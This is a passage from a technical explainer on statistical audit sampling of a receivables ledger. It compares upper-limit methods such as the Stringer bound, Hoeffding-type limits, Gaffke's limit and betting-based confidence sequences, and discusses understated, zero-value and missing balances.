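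Extending a sample increases the risk of accepting a bad ledger, because it gives the ledger a second chance to pass. Suppose an auditor accepts after 100 clean selections, but after exactly one error extends the sample to 159 and accepts if there are no more errors. Each step uses the correct 95% factor. If 3% of the money is wholly false, the auditor has a 4.8% chance of accepting at the first step and a further 2.4% chance at the second, so the overall risk is 7.2% rather than 5%. To keep it at 5%, the auditor has to plan both stages together. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), which the US Government Accountability Office wrote for audits of federal agencies, lists expanding a sample among the matters on which auditors should consult. The current edition, GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), states more broadly that auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist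 when they apply complex statistical concepts.

Lowering the confidence level after seeing the result is much harder to defend. At 90% the limit for the same two errors would be about $154,000, which still fails, and at 85% it would pass. But the auditor chose 95% based on the strength of the other evidence, and two errors in the sample are no reason to think that evidence is now stronger. If the company will not adjust the balance and further work does not lower the limit, the auditor has to consider the effect on the audit opinion.

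### Planning for some misstatement

Almost any error in the sample would have made the original plan fail. Basic precision used up the whole tolerable misstatement, so a single balance overstated by 1% would have pushed the limit over $150,000. An auditor who expects some errors should start with a larger sample.

To be able to accept the ledger after finding one wholly false balance, the auditor replaces the factor 2.996 in the sample-size formula with 4.744, which raises the sample from 100 to 159. Allowing for two raises the factor to 6.296 and the sample to 210. In practice, auditors usually start from an expected amount of misstatement and look up the sample size in a table, such as the one in the AICPA's guide. The latest edition of the guide is *Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2025), but the figures below come from the 2017 edition, as reproduced in *Benchmark against Appendix C (AICPA 2017)*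 (Derks, 2025). They apply to 95% confidence and a tolerable misstatement of 3% of the recorded total, and the dollar amounts are calculated here for the $5,000,000 ledger.

| Expected misstatement | Share of tolerable misstatement | Selections | Sampling interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 0% | 100 | $50,000 |
| $15,000 | 10% | 123 | $40,700 |
| $30,000 | 20% | 155 | $32,300 |
| $45,000 | 30% | 200 | $25,000 |
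| $60,000 | 40% | 270 | $18,500 |
| $75,000 | 50% | 385 | $13,000 |

The sample grows at an increasing rate because the gap between the expected and tolerable misstatement narrows. If the auditor had planned for $30,000 of misstatement, the two taints of 0.40 and 0.10 would have given an upper limit of about $124,000, which would have supported acceptance.

The table uses the same Poisson calculation, with the expected taints counted as a fractional number of complete errors. At 155 selections, an expected misstatement of $30,000 amounts to 0.93 of an error, so the figure is close to the 159 for one whole error. Derks wrote the file to test his own open-source software against the AICPA's table, and the sample sizes agree closely, though he notes a few small discrepancies in a column for expected taints. Such checks are useful because auditors often depend on commercial programs and internal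 spreadsheets that hide the calculations, as Derks (2023) points out in *Statistical Audit Sampling with R*. The table also agrees with an example from a commercial program, HighBond, whose *Monetary unit sampling tutorial* calculates a sample size between the table's 200 and 270 (219 selections) for an expected misstatement of one third of the tolerable amount.

Planning for no misstatement gives the smallest sample but makes the auditor more likely to reject an acceptable ledger. Suppose $25,000 of the ledger, or 0.5%, is wholly false. This is well below the tolerable misstatement, so the auditor ought to accept. A sample of 100 that permits no errors will fail 39% of the time. The failure rate drops to 19% with 159 selections and one permitted error, and to 9% with 210 selections and two permitted errors. All three plans keep the risk of incorrect acceptance at 5% or less. The additional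 selections make unnecessary further work less likely for both the company and the auditor.

Many ledgers are probably worse than that. In the receivables that Neter, Johnson and Leitch studied, a median of 4% of the dollars belonged to misstated balances, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*. At that rate, an auditor has less than a 2% chance of drawing 100 dollars without finding an error. The accounting firm had picked those audits because they contained many errors, so they are not typical. Still, an auditor who found errors last year and plans for none this year will probably end up extending the sample.

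### What 95% confidence means

A 95% confidence level is a claim that no more than 5% of samples give a limit below the true overstatement, whatever its size. Suppose $200,000 of the receivables are wholly false. With 100 random draws, about 1.7% of possible samples contain no false dollar, and from each of those the auditor would compute a limit of $149,800, which is too low. Every other sample contains at least one complete error and gives a limit of $237,200 or more, which is high enough.

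The Office of the Auditor General of Canada describes 95% confidence as accepting "a 95% probability of being right". That description is fair before the auditor draws the sample, but once a balance has passed, the probability that the auditor is right to accept it can be far from 95%.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 ledgers of $5,000,000 each. The 100 bad ledgers each contain $150,000 of false balances, and the 900 good ones each contain $25,000. If the auditor accepts a ledger only after 100 clean selections, about 5 bad ledgers and 545 good ones pass, so fewer than 1% of the accepted ledgers are bad. If 900 ledgers were bad and 100 were good, about 43 bad ledgers and 61 good ones would pass with the same sample size and 95% factor, and 41% of the accepted ledgers would be bad.

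To get an actual probability, the auditor must take a Bayesian approach and state beforehand how likely different amounts of misstatement are. Cox and Snell proposed such a method in 1979. The survey applies it to a clean sample of 100, assuming beforehand that errors affect about 10% of the items and that the average taint is about 40%. The 95% limit is then roughly 1.2% of the recorded money, or $59,000 on this ledger, compared with $147,600 from the binomial formula. Much of the difference comes from assuming that most errors are partial. That may be reasonable for a company with a long record of small billing mistakes, but not if the auditor suspects invented customers.

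HighBond's tutorial also explains the 95% by saying that a sample drawn 100 times would be "representative" 95 times. This is too vague to help much, because a sample can give a valid limit and still look little like the ledger, as the one with two errors might. The 95% also isn't the share of customers whose balances are correct, or the share of the money that is. The best estimate of the misstatement from the sample with the $192,500 limit is still $25,000, so the limit doesn't suggest that the misstatement is close to that amount.

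Non-sampling risk adds to the 5%. If an auditor independently overlooked one false balance in five, the chance of a seemingly clean sample from a ledger with 3% of its money false would be 0.976^100, or 8.8%, instead of 4.8%. The computed limit would still be $150,000. The auditor would need about 125 selections to restore the intended protection.

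## How far the upper limit can be trusted

The coverage of an upper limit is the percentage of samples in which the limit is at least as large as the true overstatement. If coverage is below the stated 95%, auditors accept bad ledgers more often than they intend. If coverage is close to 100%, the limits are probably higher than they need to be.

### Three limits from one sample

The sample of 100 selections with taints of 0.40 and 0.10 gives very different limits under three methods. All three assume that the auditor draws the dollars independently.

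| Method | Upper limit | Assumption about taints | Support for the 95% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Normal approximation | $59,000 | Their sample average roughly follows a normal curve | Theory for large samples |
| Stringer bound | $192,500 | Between 0 and 1 | Simulations and partial theory |
| Hoeffding's inequality | $637,000 | Between 0 and 1 | Proof for every ledger and sample size |

When errors are rare, many samples are clean, meaning they contain no errors, and the normal formula gives those samples an upper limit of zero. If $50,000 of the receivables, or 1%, is wholly false, about 37% of samples are clean, so the limit is at least as large as the true error only 63% of the time. If $150,000 is false, samples with one false balance also give a limit that is too low. An auditor who can tolerate $150,000 would then accept the ledger 19% of the time instead of 5%.

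Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, found the same failure in a more general setting. He calculated the coverage of several 95% intervals for 3,321 populations whose values were 0, ½ or 1. With 30 observations, the coverage of the normal interval fell as low as 31%. This minimum occurs when one value in 80 differs from the rest, because 69% of samples then show no variation and the interval shrinks to a point. Student's t, the usual correction for small samples, had the same minimum coverage.

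Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, has no such weakness. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the sample average falls more than ε below the true mean is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 100 gives ε = 12.2%, or $612,000 on this ledger. The auditor adds that margin to the projected $25,000. The margin is the same whatever the sample contains, because it allows for a ledger in which half the money is false. An auditor would need 1,665 clean selections to bring the limit below $150,000.

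Most of that excess comes from using a simplified formula. Bentkus, Kalosha and van Zuijlen (2004), in *Confidence bounds for the mean in nonparametric multisample problems*, start from a stronger inequality in the same 1963 paper. With x as the average taint in the sample, the limit is the largest share λ for which

[(λ/x)^x × ((1 − λ)/(1 − x))^(1 − x)]^n ≥ 0.05.

For the two-error sample, this gives 4.5% of the money, or about $226,000. For a clean sample, it reduces to (1 − λ)^n = 0.05, the exact binomial limit. So a fully proven limit need be only about 17% higher than the Stringer bound for the two-error sample, and no higher for a clean one.

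### The evidence for the Stringer bound

The Stringer bound's coverage depends on how the misstatement is spread. The table shows three versions of the $5,000,000 ledger, each overstated by $150,000. The coverage figures are exact calculations for 100 independent draws. The last column gives the limit from a sample with the average number of errors.

| Where the $150,000 lies | Normal coverage | Stringer coverage | Typical Stringer limit |
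|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $150,000 of balances, wholly false | 81% | 95.2% | $388,000 |
| $300,000 of balances, half false | 86% | 99.8% | $371,000 |
| $1,500,000 of balances, one-tenth false | 92% | over 99.9% | $338,000 |

The upper limit equals the ordinary Poisson limit when the misstated balances are wholly false, and its actual reliability is then barely above the stated confidence level. When the errors are small, the limit almost never falls below the true overstatement, but it is typically more than twice as large. Much of this excess comes from basic precision, which assumes that any misstated balance the sample missed is wholly false, even after the auditor has found 30 errors of 10% each and none larger.

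Simulations on more realistic ledgers show the same pattern. Neter and Loebbecke (1975), in *Behavior of Major Statistical Estimators in Sampling Accounting Populations*, drew repeated samples from test populations built from real accounting data. When errors were rare, intervals based on the normal distribution often fell well short of their stated confidence. Later simulations of the Stringer bound have generally found coverage above the stated level. Swinamer compared the Stringer bound with six other methods on simulated receivables and inventory and on four sets of real audit data, and no method was best in every case. Simulations cover only the ledgers included in them, so statisticians have also looked for a proof.

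Bickel (1992), in *Inference and Auditing*, argued that the Stringer bound is conservative when the sample is large. Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the Asymptotic Behaviour of the Stringer Bound*, showed that this holds only at confidence levels of 50% and above.

The earlier picture of the Stringer bound as an average of ordinary limits, one for each layer of cents, helps to explain why 50% is the dividing line. If p is the share of dollars that are false in a given layer, that layer's limit in a large sample is roughly

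p + z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is the normal multiplier, 1.645 at 95% confidence. The average of the p's is the share of money wrong, which is the quantity the auditor wants. The average of the margins is z/√n times the average of the layers' standard deviations. The correct margin would use the standard deviation of the taints themselves, and this can never be larger than the average over the layers. Above 50% confidence z is positive, so the bound adds too much and errs on the safe side. Below 50% z is negative, so it subtracts too much.

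Suppose that 1% of the money in a ledger is in wholly false balances and another 4% is in balances overstated by 20%. The Stringer margin is then 16% too wide, and a bound stated at 95% confidence has nearly 97% coverage. Some firms use low confidence levels, and the PCAOB's risk model can produce levels below 50%. If the controls and the other tests would each miss a material misstatement 30% of the time, the allowable risk is 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.3), or 56%, which means 44% confidence. In this ledger, the Stringer bound's coverage would then be about one percentage point below the stated 44%, a small error compared with the guesswork in the two 30% figures.

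It seems to be an open question whether the bound has 95% coverage at the sample sizes auditors use. Nobody appears to have published a general proof that it does at every sample size, or a ledger in which it fails. Large-sample theory helps little with 100 selections and two errors, because most layers then contain no errors.

### Tighter limits and what they assume

After a clean sample, the upper limit can't be lowered much without assuming something about the errors. Suppose a formula gave a limit of $100,000 after 100 clean selections. A ledger with $101,000 of false balances produces a clean sample 13% of the time, so the formula's limit would be too low for that ledger at least that often. The binomial limit, $147,600, is the lowest that protects against every such ledger. A better method therefore has to get more information from the errors it finds or use outside information.

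*Estimating the Total Overstatement Error in Accounting Populations* (Fienberg, Neter and Leitch, 1977) uses a multinomial bound. Each taint is rounded to a whole number of cents per dollar, so every selected dollar falls into one of 101 classes. The auditor considers all possible samples no worse than the one observed. The limit is the largest overstatement for which the chance of getting one of those samples is at least 5%.

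For the two-error sample, "no worse" could mean at most two errors, with the larger taint no more than 0.40 and the smaller no more than 0.10. Under that definition, the ledger that gives the limit has about 2.8% of its money in wholly false balances, 0.6% in balances with a taint of 0.40 and 0.3% in balances with a taint of 0.10. The limit is about $154,000, much lower than the Stringer bound. But the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of errors. The 95% confidence level is also uncertain, because this definition can't rank some samples. For example, one taint of 0.50 is neither clearly better nor worse than two taints of 0.20. Without a single ranking, the samples that give too low a limit can have a combined probability above 5%.

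The cell bound, from Leslie, Teitlebaum and Anderson's *Dollar-Unit Sampling* (1979), is simpler and is used with cell selection. The auditor starts from basic precision and takes the errors in order, largest taint first. After each error, the new limit is either the previous limit plus the new taint times the interval, or the limit that would apply if every error in the ledger had the average taint found so far, whichever is larger. In this sample the first figure is larger both times, so the limit is (2.996 + 0.40 + 0.10) × $50,000, or $174,800.

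Dworin and Grimlund's moment bound (1984) replaces the normal curve with a gamma distribution, which is skewed. It fits the gamma to the sample's mean, variance and skewness, after adding one hypothetical error for caution. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of errors, which made the bound an attractive substitute for the multinomial bound, which needs more. The evidence for its coverage comes from simulations.

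Bayesian methods use information from outside the sample. In *On Sampling and the Estimation of Rare Errors* (1979), Cox and Snell assigned one probability distribution to the share of dollars in error and another to the average taint, then updated both from the sample. Under the assumptions about error rates and taints described earlier, this can lower the limit after a clean sample to $59,000. If $65,000 of the ledger is wholly false, 27% of samples will be clean, so the limit will be too low at least 27% of the time. A Bayesian would reply that such ledgers are rare and that the limit is right on average over the ledgers the auditor expects to meet. The strength of that defence depends on how well the auditor knows the client.

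Tsui, Matsumura and Tsui's multinomial–Dirichlet bound uses the same 101 classes as the multinomial bound. Its prior works like a set of imaginary selections that the auditor adds to the real ones. In Swinamer's comparison, this bound had the best coverage across varied populations. The Cox and Snell bound and a Bayesian bound based on the normal distribution gave smaller upper limits that were still reliable, but only for particular kinds of ledger.

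Software makes such methods easy to apply. Derks's open-source audit package, for example, can express prior evidence as a beta distribution. If an auditor treats the company's controls as equivalent to 30 imaginary clean selections, 100 real clean selections give a limit of about $114,000 instead of $147,600. If the controls are actually ineffective, coverage can fall to about 90%. Auditors already accept a similar risk when they lower the confidence level because of other evidence, but the imaginary selections make its size easier to see.

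### A new limit with a proof

The Stringer bound has no finite-sample proof, but a different limit now does. Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) independently arrived at the same limit. It proved the limit's coverage when the values are all 0 or 1, and for a slightly wider class, but could support the general case only with simulations. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) then proved Gaffke's conjecture for every sample size. The proof dates from July 2026, so few people have had time to check it, though several later papers already rely on it.

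An upper limit for the two-error sample can be found by simulation. Cutting the $5,000,000 at 100 random points makes 101 pieces. As in the sample, one piece gets a taint of 0.40, one gets 0.10 and 98 get zero. The last piece counts as wholly false and stands for whatever the sample missed. Multiplying each piece's size by its taint and adding the results gives the total overstatement. Over many repetitions, 95% of the totals do not exceed $177,300, which is about 8% below the Stringer bound. In Bayesian terms, this is a multinomial–Dirichlet limit whose prior is one imaginary, wholly false selection.

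The random cuts also show that the two limits are built from the same layers of cents. The Stringer bound takes the 95% limit for each layer and then averages those limits, while Gaffke's limit averages the layers first and takes the 95% limit of the result. With binomial factors in place of Poisson ones, the Stringer bound for this sample is $189,200, still above Gaffke's. If the Stringer bound were above Gaffke's limit for every possible sample at 95% confidence, the new proof would also settle the old question about the Stringer bound. At 70% confidence, however, a sample with a single taint of 0.95 gives a Stringer bound slightly below Gaffke's limit, so the order does not hold at every confidence level.

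Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* that the interval's width approaches that of the normal interval as samples grow, whereas the Stringer margin can stay too wide however many items the auditor examines. "Inadmissible" means that some other valid test is never worse and sometimes better, but they do not yet have a generally useful tighter interval. For samples of up to 30 with three possible values, Abraham found that Gaffke's interval was the narrowest of those that kept their stated coverage. His free software computes it in under a millisecond.

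The gain is modest when errors are small. For the sample with 30 taints of 0.10, Gaffke's limit is about $300,000, compared with the Stringer bound's $338,000 and a true overstatement of $150,000. Without assumptions about the ledger, even a good method has to allow for a few wholly false balances that the sample missed.

The proof also requires independent draws, which systematic selection does not provide. Cell selection does, but the share of false money differs from cell to cell. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that the bound can be interpreted in terms of the average only if the draws have a common mean or some further restriction holds. The limit still holds for a clean sample from cells. If pᵢ is the false share in cell i, the chance of missing all the false money is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), which is never more than it would be if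 every cell had the average share. This argument does not cover samples that contain errors, so an auditor who wants the full guarantee should draw the dollars at random from the whole ledger.

A similar difficulty arises when a company's branches are sampled separately. Bentkus and colleagues devised Hoeffding-type limits for this case because the Stringer bound does not extend to several samples and they knew of no other method. They tested these limits on two simulated branches of $10,000 each, one with errors in 5% of its dollars and the other in 30%, using samples of 30 to 240, and described the results as "highly conservative". Sampling branches separately, like any stratification, can reduce the variance of the estimate, but a conservative limit may offset much of that benefit.

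### Sampling until the evidence is sufficient

All the limits so far assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. In the earlier two-stage plan, extending the sample after one error raised the risk from 5% to 7.2%. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, avoid this problem with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each item examined. The probability that even one of these intervals excludes the true misstated share is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop whenever the current interval is good enough.

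Their method comes from gambling. The simplified version below assumes that each dollar is drawn independently, and it tests the claim that $150,000 of the receivables, or 3%, is overstated.

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each selection, stakes part of it on the selected dollar being genuine.
2. If the dollar is genuine, the stake grows by a factor of 1/0.97. If it is wholly false, the stake is lost. A taint of t multiplies the stake by (1 − t)/0.97.
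3. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because the average taint is 3% and the stake on average neither grows nor shrinks.
4. In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality. An auditor who reaches $20 therefore rejects the claim at 95% confidence.

Running the same game against every possible share gives an upper limit, which is the largest share the auditor has not yet rejected.

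If the auditor stakes everything each time, 99 clean selections are enough, the same number as in a fixed sample with the exact binomial formula. But a single wholly false balance reduces the auditor's money to zero, with no way to recover. With a smaller stake, the auditor keeps some money after an error but gains less from each clean selection. An auditor who expects 0.5% of the audited money to be wholly false gets the fastest average growth by staking five-sixths each time.

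| Wholly false balances found | Fixed sample size | Selections needed when betting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 118 |
| 1 | 159 | 190 |
| 2 | 210 | 261 |

Betting takes roughly a fifth more selections in each row, but the auditor doesn't have to choose the row beforehand. With the taints of 0.40 and 0.10, the auditor would have $7.76 after 100 selections and would need 38 more clean ones to reach $20. Under the Stringer bound, the auditor needed only 29 more, but that figure didn't account for the auditor having already looked at the first 100.

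Shekhar and colleagues' rule adjusts the stake as results come in, using only the items already examined, so the auditor does not have to guess the best stake. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies the same kind of betting to checking dataset labels and caps each stake at 90% of the level at which the worst possible label would lose all the money.

The full method also samples without replacement, so the auditor never examines the same item twice. After each item, the total misstatement must be at least the amount already found and at most that amount plus all the unexamined money. These limits don't depend on probability, and they help most when a few large items hold most of the value. The auditor can also examine items in batches, which is more practical than sending one confirmation letter and waiting for the reply before choosing the next customer.

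The method allows any selection chances, so Shekhar and colleagues asked which ones would make the interval narrow fastest. Using an approximation to the growth of the money at each bet, they found that an item's best chance of selection is proportional to the amount misstated, which is its value times the fraction of that value in error. Each selected item's error divided by its chance of selection then equals the total misstatement exactly, so the estimate has no variance. An auditor who knew these amounts would not need to sample. When nothing is known about the errors, Shekhar and colleagues weight by value alone, because this gives the smallest possible range of results in the worst case. The cap on overstatement led to the same reason for preferring monetary unit sampling.

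Their simulations compared value-weighted with equal-chance selection. Large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. In some runs the large transactions were 40–50% misstated and the small ones at most 1%, and in others the pattern was reversed. The target was an interval no wider than 5% of the total, at 95% confidence. Value weighting needed fewer audited transactions in all four settings, even when the small transactions had the larger error fractions, and its advantage was greatest when large transactions were few. Equal-chance selection without the floor and ceiling always ended in a complete audit. However, every transaction in these simulations was at least slightly wrong, while in most real ledgers the great majority of items have no error, so the savings may be quite different.

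The paper also uses predictions from an AI system that scores each transaction for likely error. If the auditor knows that every score is close to the true error fraction, for example within 10%, the auditor can select transactions in proportion to value times score. In the simulations, this needed fewer audits than selecting by value alone. Auditors will rarely know that the scores are this accurate, since a system trained on other companies may do badly on a new one. They can instead keep selecting by value and use the scores only to adjust the estimate. The adjustment gives the scores more weight when they have matched the audited results so far, and little weight when they have not. The interval remains valid even if the scores are useless, although bad scores save no work. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers funded the research, and the scores in these experiments were artificial,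 generated from the true errors.

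## Understated, zero-value and missing items

A company's books can understate a debt or leave it out. Monetary unit sampling is weak against these errors because an item's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount, which the errors reduce.

### Four cases

An early edition of the AICPA's sampling guide compares each recorded dollar to a hook that snags the whole balance containing it. An understated balance is therefore less likely to be selected than it would be at its correct value, and a zero balance can't be selected at all. The table shows this for the $5,000,000 of receivables, with a sampling interval of $50,000.

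| Case | What the books show | What is true | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded too low | Customer owes $100 | Customer owes $60,000 | Small: 0.2% |
| Recorded at zero | Customer owes $0 | Customer owes $60,000 | Nil |
| Negative balance | Customer has a credit of $2,000 | Unknown | Undefined until the auditor adopts a rule |
| Absent from the books | No entry | Customer owes $60,000 | Nil under any rule |

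An understated item can still have a high chance of selection. If the books show $40,000 for the customer who owes $60,000, the auditor has an 80% chance of selecting the balance, whereas selection would be certain if the books showed the full $60,000. An understated item's chance is always lower than its true amount would justify, unless the recorded amount is already large enough to make selection certain.

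Monetary unit sampling can't select an item with a zero balance, and its taint is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero. The same applies to a benefit claim that an agency refused, since the recorded payment is zero.

Selection strictly in proportion to value doesn't work for negative balances, because a $2,000 credit would have a −4% chance of selection. Credits also make the running total assign some dollars to two customers. If one customer owes $12,000, the next has a $2,000 credit and a third owes $5,000, the total rises to 12,000, falls to 10,000 and rises to 15,000, so dollars 10,001 to 12,000 belong to both the first customer and the third. HighBond avoids this by using absolute values. Its example has five records with a net total of minus 75 cents, which gives no usable interval, but an absolute total of $11.75. With absolute values, the $2,000 credit has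 a 4% chance of selection, but it has no chance if the auditor removes credits from the ledger.

Credits matter even to an auditor who worries only about overstatement. If the books show a customer's credit as $100 when the company owes that customer $60,000, net receivables are $59,900 too high.

Monetary unit sampling cannot select a missing item or a zero-value item. The auditor can still examine every zero-value account separately, because these accounts, unlike missing items, are on the list.

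### A $60,000 debt recorded at $100

Suppose the auditor does happen to select the $100 balance. The calculation is then

taint = (100 − 60,000) / 100 = −599,

projected misstatement = −599 × $50,000 = −$29,950,000.

The auditor would project an understatement of about $30 million on a $5 million ledger because one customer's balance is $59,900 too low.

The estimator is still unbiased, because one start in 500 selects this balance and 1/500 of −$29,950,000 is −$59,900, the true misstatement. But the customer adds nothing to the projection in 499 samples out of 500, and adds 500 times the true misstatement in the other one. The standard deviation from this customer alone is about $1.3 million.

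A larger sample would not fix this at any reasonable cost. To have a 95% chance of selecting a $100 balance, the auditor would need an interval of about $105, or about 47,500 selections. Giving every customer an equal chance of selection works better here, though still not well. If the ledger lists 1,100 customers, 100 equal-chance draws have about a 9% chance of including this one, and if they did, the projection would be −$659,000. The standard deviation falls to about $200,000, which is still more than three times the error.

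The Stringer bound has a different problem because it assumes that taints lie between 0 and 1. For overstatements, this assumption makes a clean sample informative. With 95% confidence, misstated balances contain no more than $150,000 of the recorded dollars, and each of those dollars can be overstated by at most one dollar. Understatement per recorded dollar has no such limit. If each recorded dollar could be understated by $599, the same clean sample would only limit the total understatement to about $90 million. If the auditor knew that no balance was understated by more than half its recorded amount, the limit would fall to $75,000, but nothing in the ledger supports that assumption.

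Nor can the auditor simply put −599 into the formula. With no other errors in the sample, the "upper limit" on overstatement would be

$50,000 × [2.996 + 1.748 × (−599)] ≈ −$52 million.

Taken literally, the result would mean the auditor could be 95% confident that the ledger was understated by at least ten times its own size. A sensible auditor who found this balance would correct it, find out why it was wrong and look for other errors with the same cause, without projecting the error to the rest of the ledger.

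### Many small false balances

An auditor who weights by value will usually still select some small overstated items if together they make up a large enough share of the ledger. Suppose the ledger contains 1,000 fictitious customers of $200 each, totaling $200,000, or 4% of the recorded value. Any one of them has only a 0.4% chance of selection in 100 draws. But each independent draw has a 4% chance of selecting one of the thousand, so the sample contains four on average, and the probability of missing them all is 0.96^100, or 1.7%.

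| Size of each false balance | Combined value of 1,000 | Share of the ledger | Chance that 100 draws miss them all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| $50 | $50,000 | 1% | 37% |
| $150 | $150,000 | 3% | 4.8% |
| $200 | $200,000 | 4% | 1.7% |

Every row has the same number of false customers, and only their combined value changes the result. A single false balance of $5,000 would be as easy to miss as a thousand of $5 each. This is appropriate for an auditor testing a total, because $5,000 of false debts does not matter much to the total, but it would be a poor way to find out how many customers the company had invented.

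The chance of detecting understated balances depends on their combined recorded value, which may be far below their true value. Suppose 1,000 customers each owe $200 more than the books show. If the books show $100 for each customer, these balances make up 2% of the ledger, and 100 draws miss them all 13% of the time. If the books show $1 for each, the draws miss them all 98% of the time, although the understatement is still $200,000. A value-weighted sample therefore has a fair chance of revealing widespread understatement in balances of some size, but it is close to useless when the understated balances hold almost none of the recorded money.

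### How often real errors are understatements

This weakness matters more for some accounts than for others. In 1981, Johnson, Leitch and Neter examined 55 receivables audits and 26 inventory audits. According to Swinamer, about 62% of the receivables populations contained only overstatements, and understatements made up more than a fifth of the errors in just 10 of the 55. Fewer than 8% of the inventory populations contained only overstatements. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that overstatements and understatements were about equally frequent in inventory.

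The understatements were also mostly small compared with the recorded amounts. In the populations with the most errors, the median understatement in receivables was 5.7% of the recorded amount for small balances and 0.4% for large ones, compared with median overstatements of 71% and 35%. A taint of −599 is therefore far outside the usual range, at least among the errors that auditors found.

Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, reviewed some twenty years of studies and found that errors in sales and receivables tended to be overstatements, while errors in accounts payable (debts the company owes) and the cost of goods sold tended to be understatements. All of these errors make a company look more profitable than it is. There are exceptions. One study found that payables of Chinese companies in Hong Kong tended to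 be overstated, because their controls did not deal properly with prepayments for purchases. In the receivables of an American freight company that Swinamer describes, overstatements and understatements nearly cancelled out, so the average error was only 22 cents, although the errors' average size, ignoring direction, was $3.89.

The evidence for receivables is weaker than it looks, because all of these studies count only the errors that auditors detected. Caster and colleagues cite five experiments in which researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements in customers' balances and then, as auditors do, wrote to the customers for confirmation. Customers were more likely to report a balance that was too high than one that was too low, as one would expect, since a customer gains nothing by pointing out an undercharge. In one experiment the letters revealed only 47% of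 the planted errors. Caster and colleagues conclude that the excess of overstatements in receivables may be an artefact of how auditors collect evidence.

If customers reported 60% of overstatements and 30% of understatements, a ledger with equal numbers of both would appear to contain twice as many overstatements as understatements. This bias could explain some of the excess, but probably not a ledger in which dozens of errors all go the same way. It also can't explain the pattern in payables, where the detected errors tend to be understatements.

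The older figures also come from audits that the accounting firm chose because they had many errors, and error rates have fallen since then. Durney, Elder and Glover, in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, found that errors were significantly smaller and less frequent after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened the rules on company controls. They suggest that criticisms of audit sampling may therefore not be serious for most applications. This is reassuring about errors in recorded items but much less so about omissions, because a study that starts from recorded items can miss the same omissions as an auditor who starts there.

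### What the standards say about selection

The AUASB's sampling standard, which follows the international standard ISA 530, requires that "each sampling unit in the population has a chance of selection" and allows the sampling units to be monetary units. In MUS the sampling unit is the dollar, and every recorded dollar has a chance of selection, so the auditor meets the requirement. A zero balance contains no dollars, so it cannot be selected, but this does not breach the requirement.

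The US wording is harder to satisfy. The PCAOB says that "all items in the population should have an opportunity to be selected". An item is most naturally a customer's balance, and a zero balance cannot be selected under MUS. The auditor can still use MUS by defining the population as the positive balances and testing the others another way, but the conclusion from the sample then covers only the positive balances.

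The two wordings probably lead to similar work, because both boards also require the auditor to choose a population that suits the purpose of the test. The AUASB adds that the auditor must obtain evidence that the population is complete. An obvious check is to add up the customer list and compare it with the total in the financial statements. This will reveal a missing page but not a deleted zero balance, which leaves the total unchanged. The check also can't show that the ledger contains every debt, since a sale that nobody recorded is missing from both figures.

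The AUASB favours large items because they may contain the greatest potential misstatement "in terms of overstatement". There is no reason to expect the largest understatements in the largest recorded balances.

### Starting from another source

The main remedy for omissions is to sample from records that include the missing items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. For unrecorded debts to suppliers, the PCAOB suggests sampling payments made after year-end. If the company paid a supplier in January for goods it received in December, the December payables balance should include that amount.

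Sampling from shipping documents instead of the books also makes the Stringer bound usable, because an understatement in the books is an overstatement in the shipping records relative to the books. Suppose the $60,000 debt arose from a single shipment, and the auditor samples shipping documents in proportion to the value shipped. At an interval of $50,000, the auditor is certain to select that document. The books show only $100 of the $60,000, so the taint, which is the error as a share of the value shipped, is 99.8%. If the books left the sale out altogether, it would be 100%. As long as the books do not record more than was shipped, every taint is again between 0 and 1, and the Stringer bound gives a limit on the value of shipments missing from the sales records.

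A second source helps only with the items it records. If goods left the warehouse without a document, the auditor will still miss the sale, though gaps in a numbered series of documents may be a warning sign. Many services involve no shipment, so they leave no shipping documents to sample. Later payments reveal only the debts that the company pays before the auditor finishes work, so a company in trouble can keep a liability out of the sample by not paying it. Shipping documents may also show quantities without prices, so the auditor has to value the goods first or choose another measure of size.

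The second population can also be much larger. A case study in the AICPA's guide describes an electrical supply company with annual sales of about $25 million and receivables of $4.25 million. Sampling a full year of its shipments at a $50,000 interval would take 500 selections, compared with 85 for the receivables. An auditor interested in the year-end balance would probably concentrate on recent shipments. The auditor in the case study instead compared the figures for consistency and tested for inventory shortages, which took less work. If goods had been shipped but not billed, the warehouse should have held less stock than the books showed. These procedures gave reasonable assurance that there was no material understatement, but they did not produce a measured upper limit.

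### Zero and credit balances

In the same case study, 40 customers had credit balances, totalling only $5,000. The auditor tested them separately as accounts payable, which is sensible because a credit balance is money the company owes. The usual concern with such debts is that the books understate them, so the small recorded total does not prove that the true total is small.

European Union rules for auditing EU funds, published on EUR-Lex, also put negative and zero-value items in a separate population, for which auditors should not calculate an error rate. This avoids meaningless projections, but the error rate for the main population then describes only the positive items.

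For zero balances, the auditor can give every account an equal chance of selection. If 60 independent draws find no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the zero-balance customers owe money. Among 300 such customers, as many as 14 could still owe something, and their recorded balances don't limit how much.

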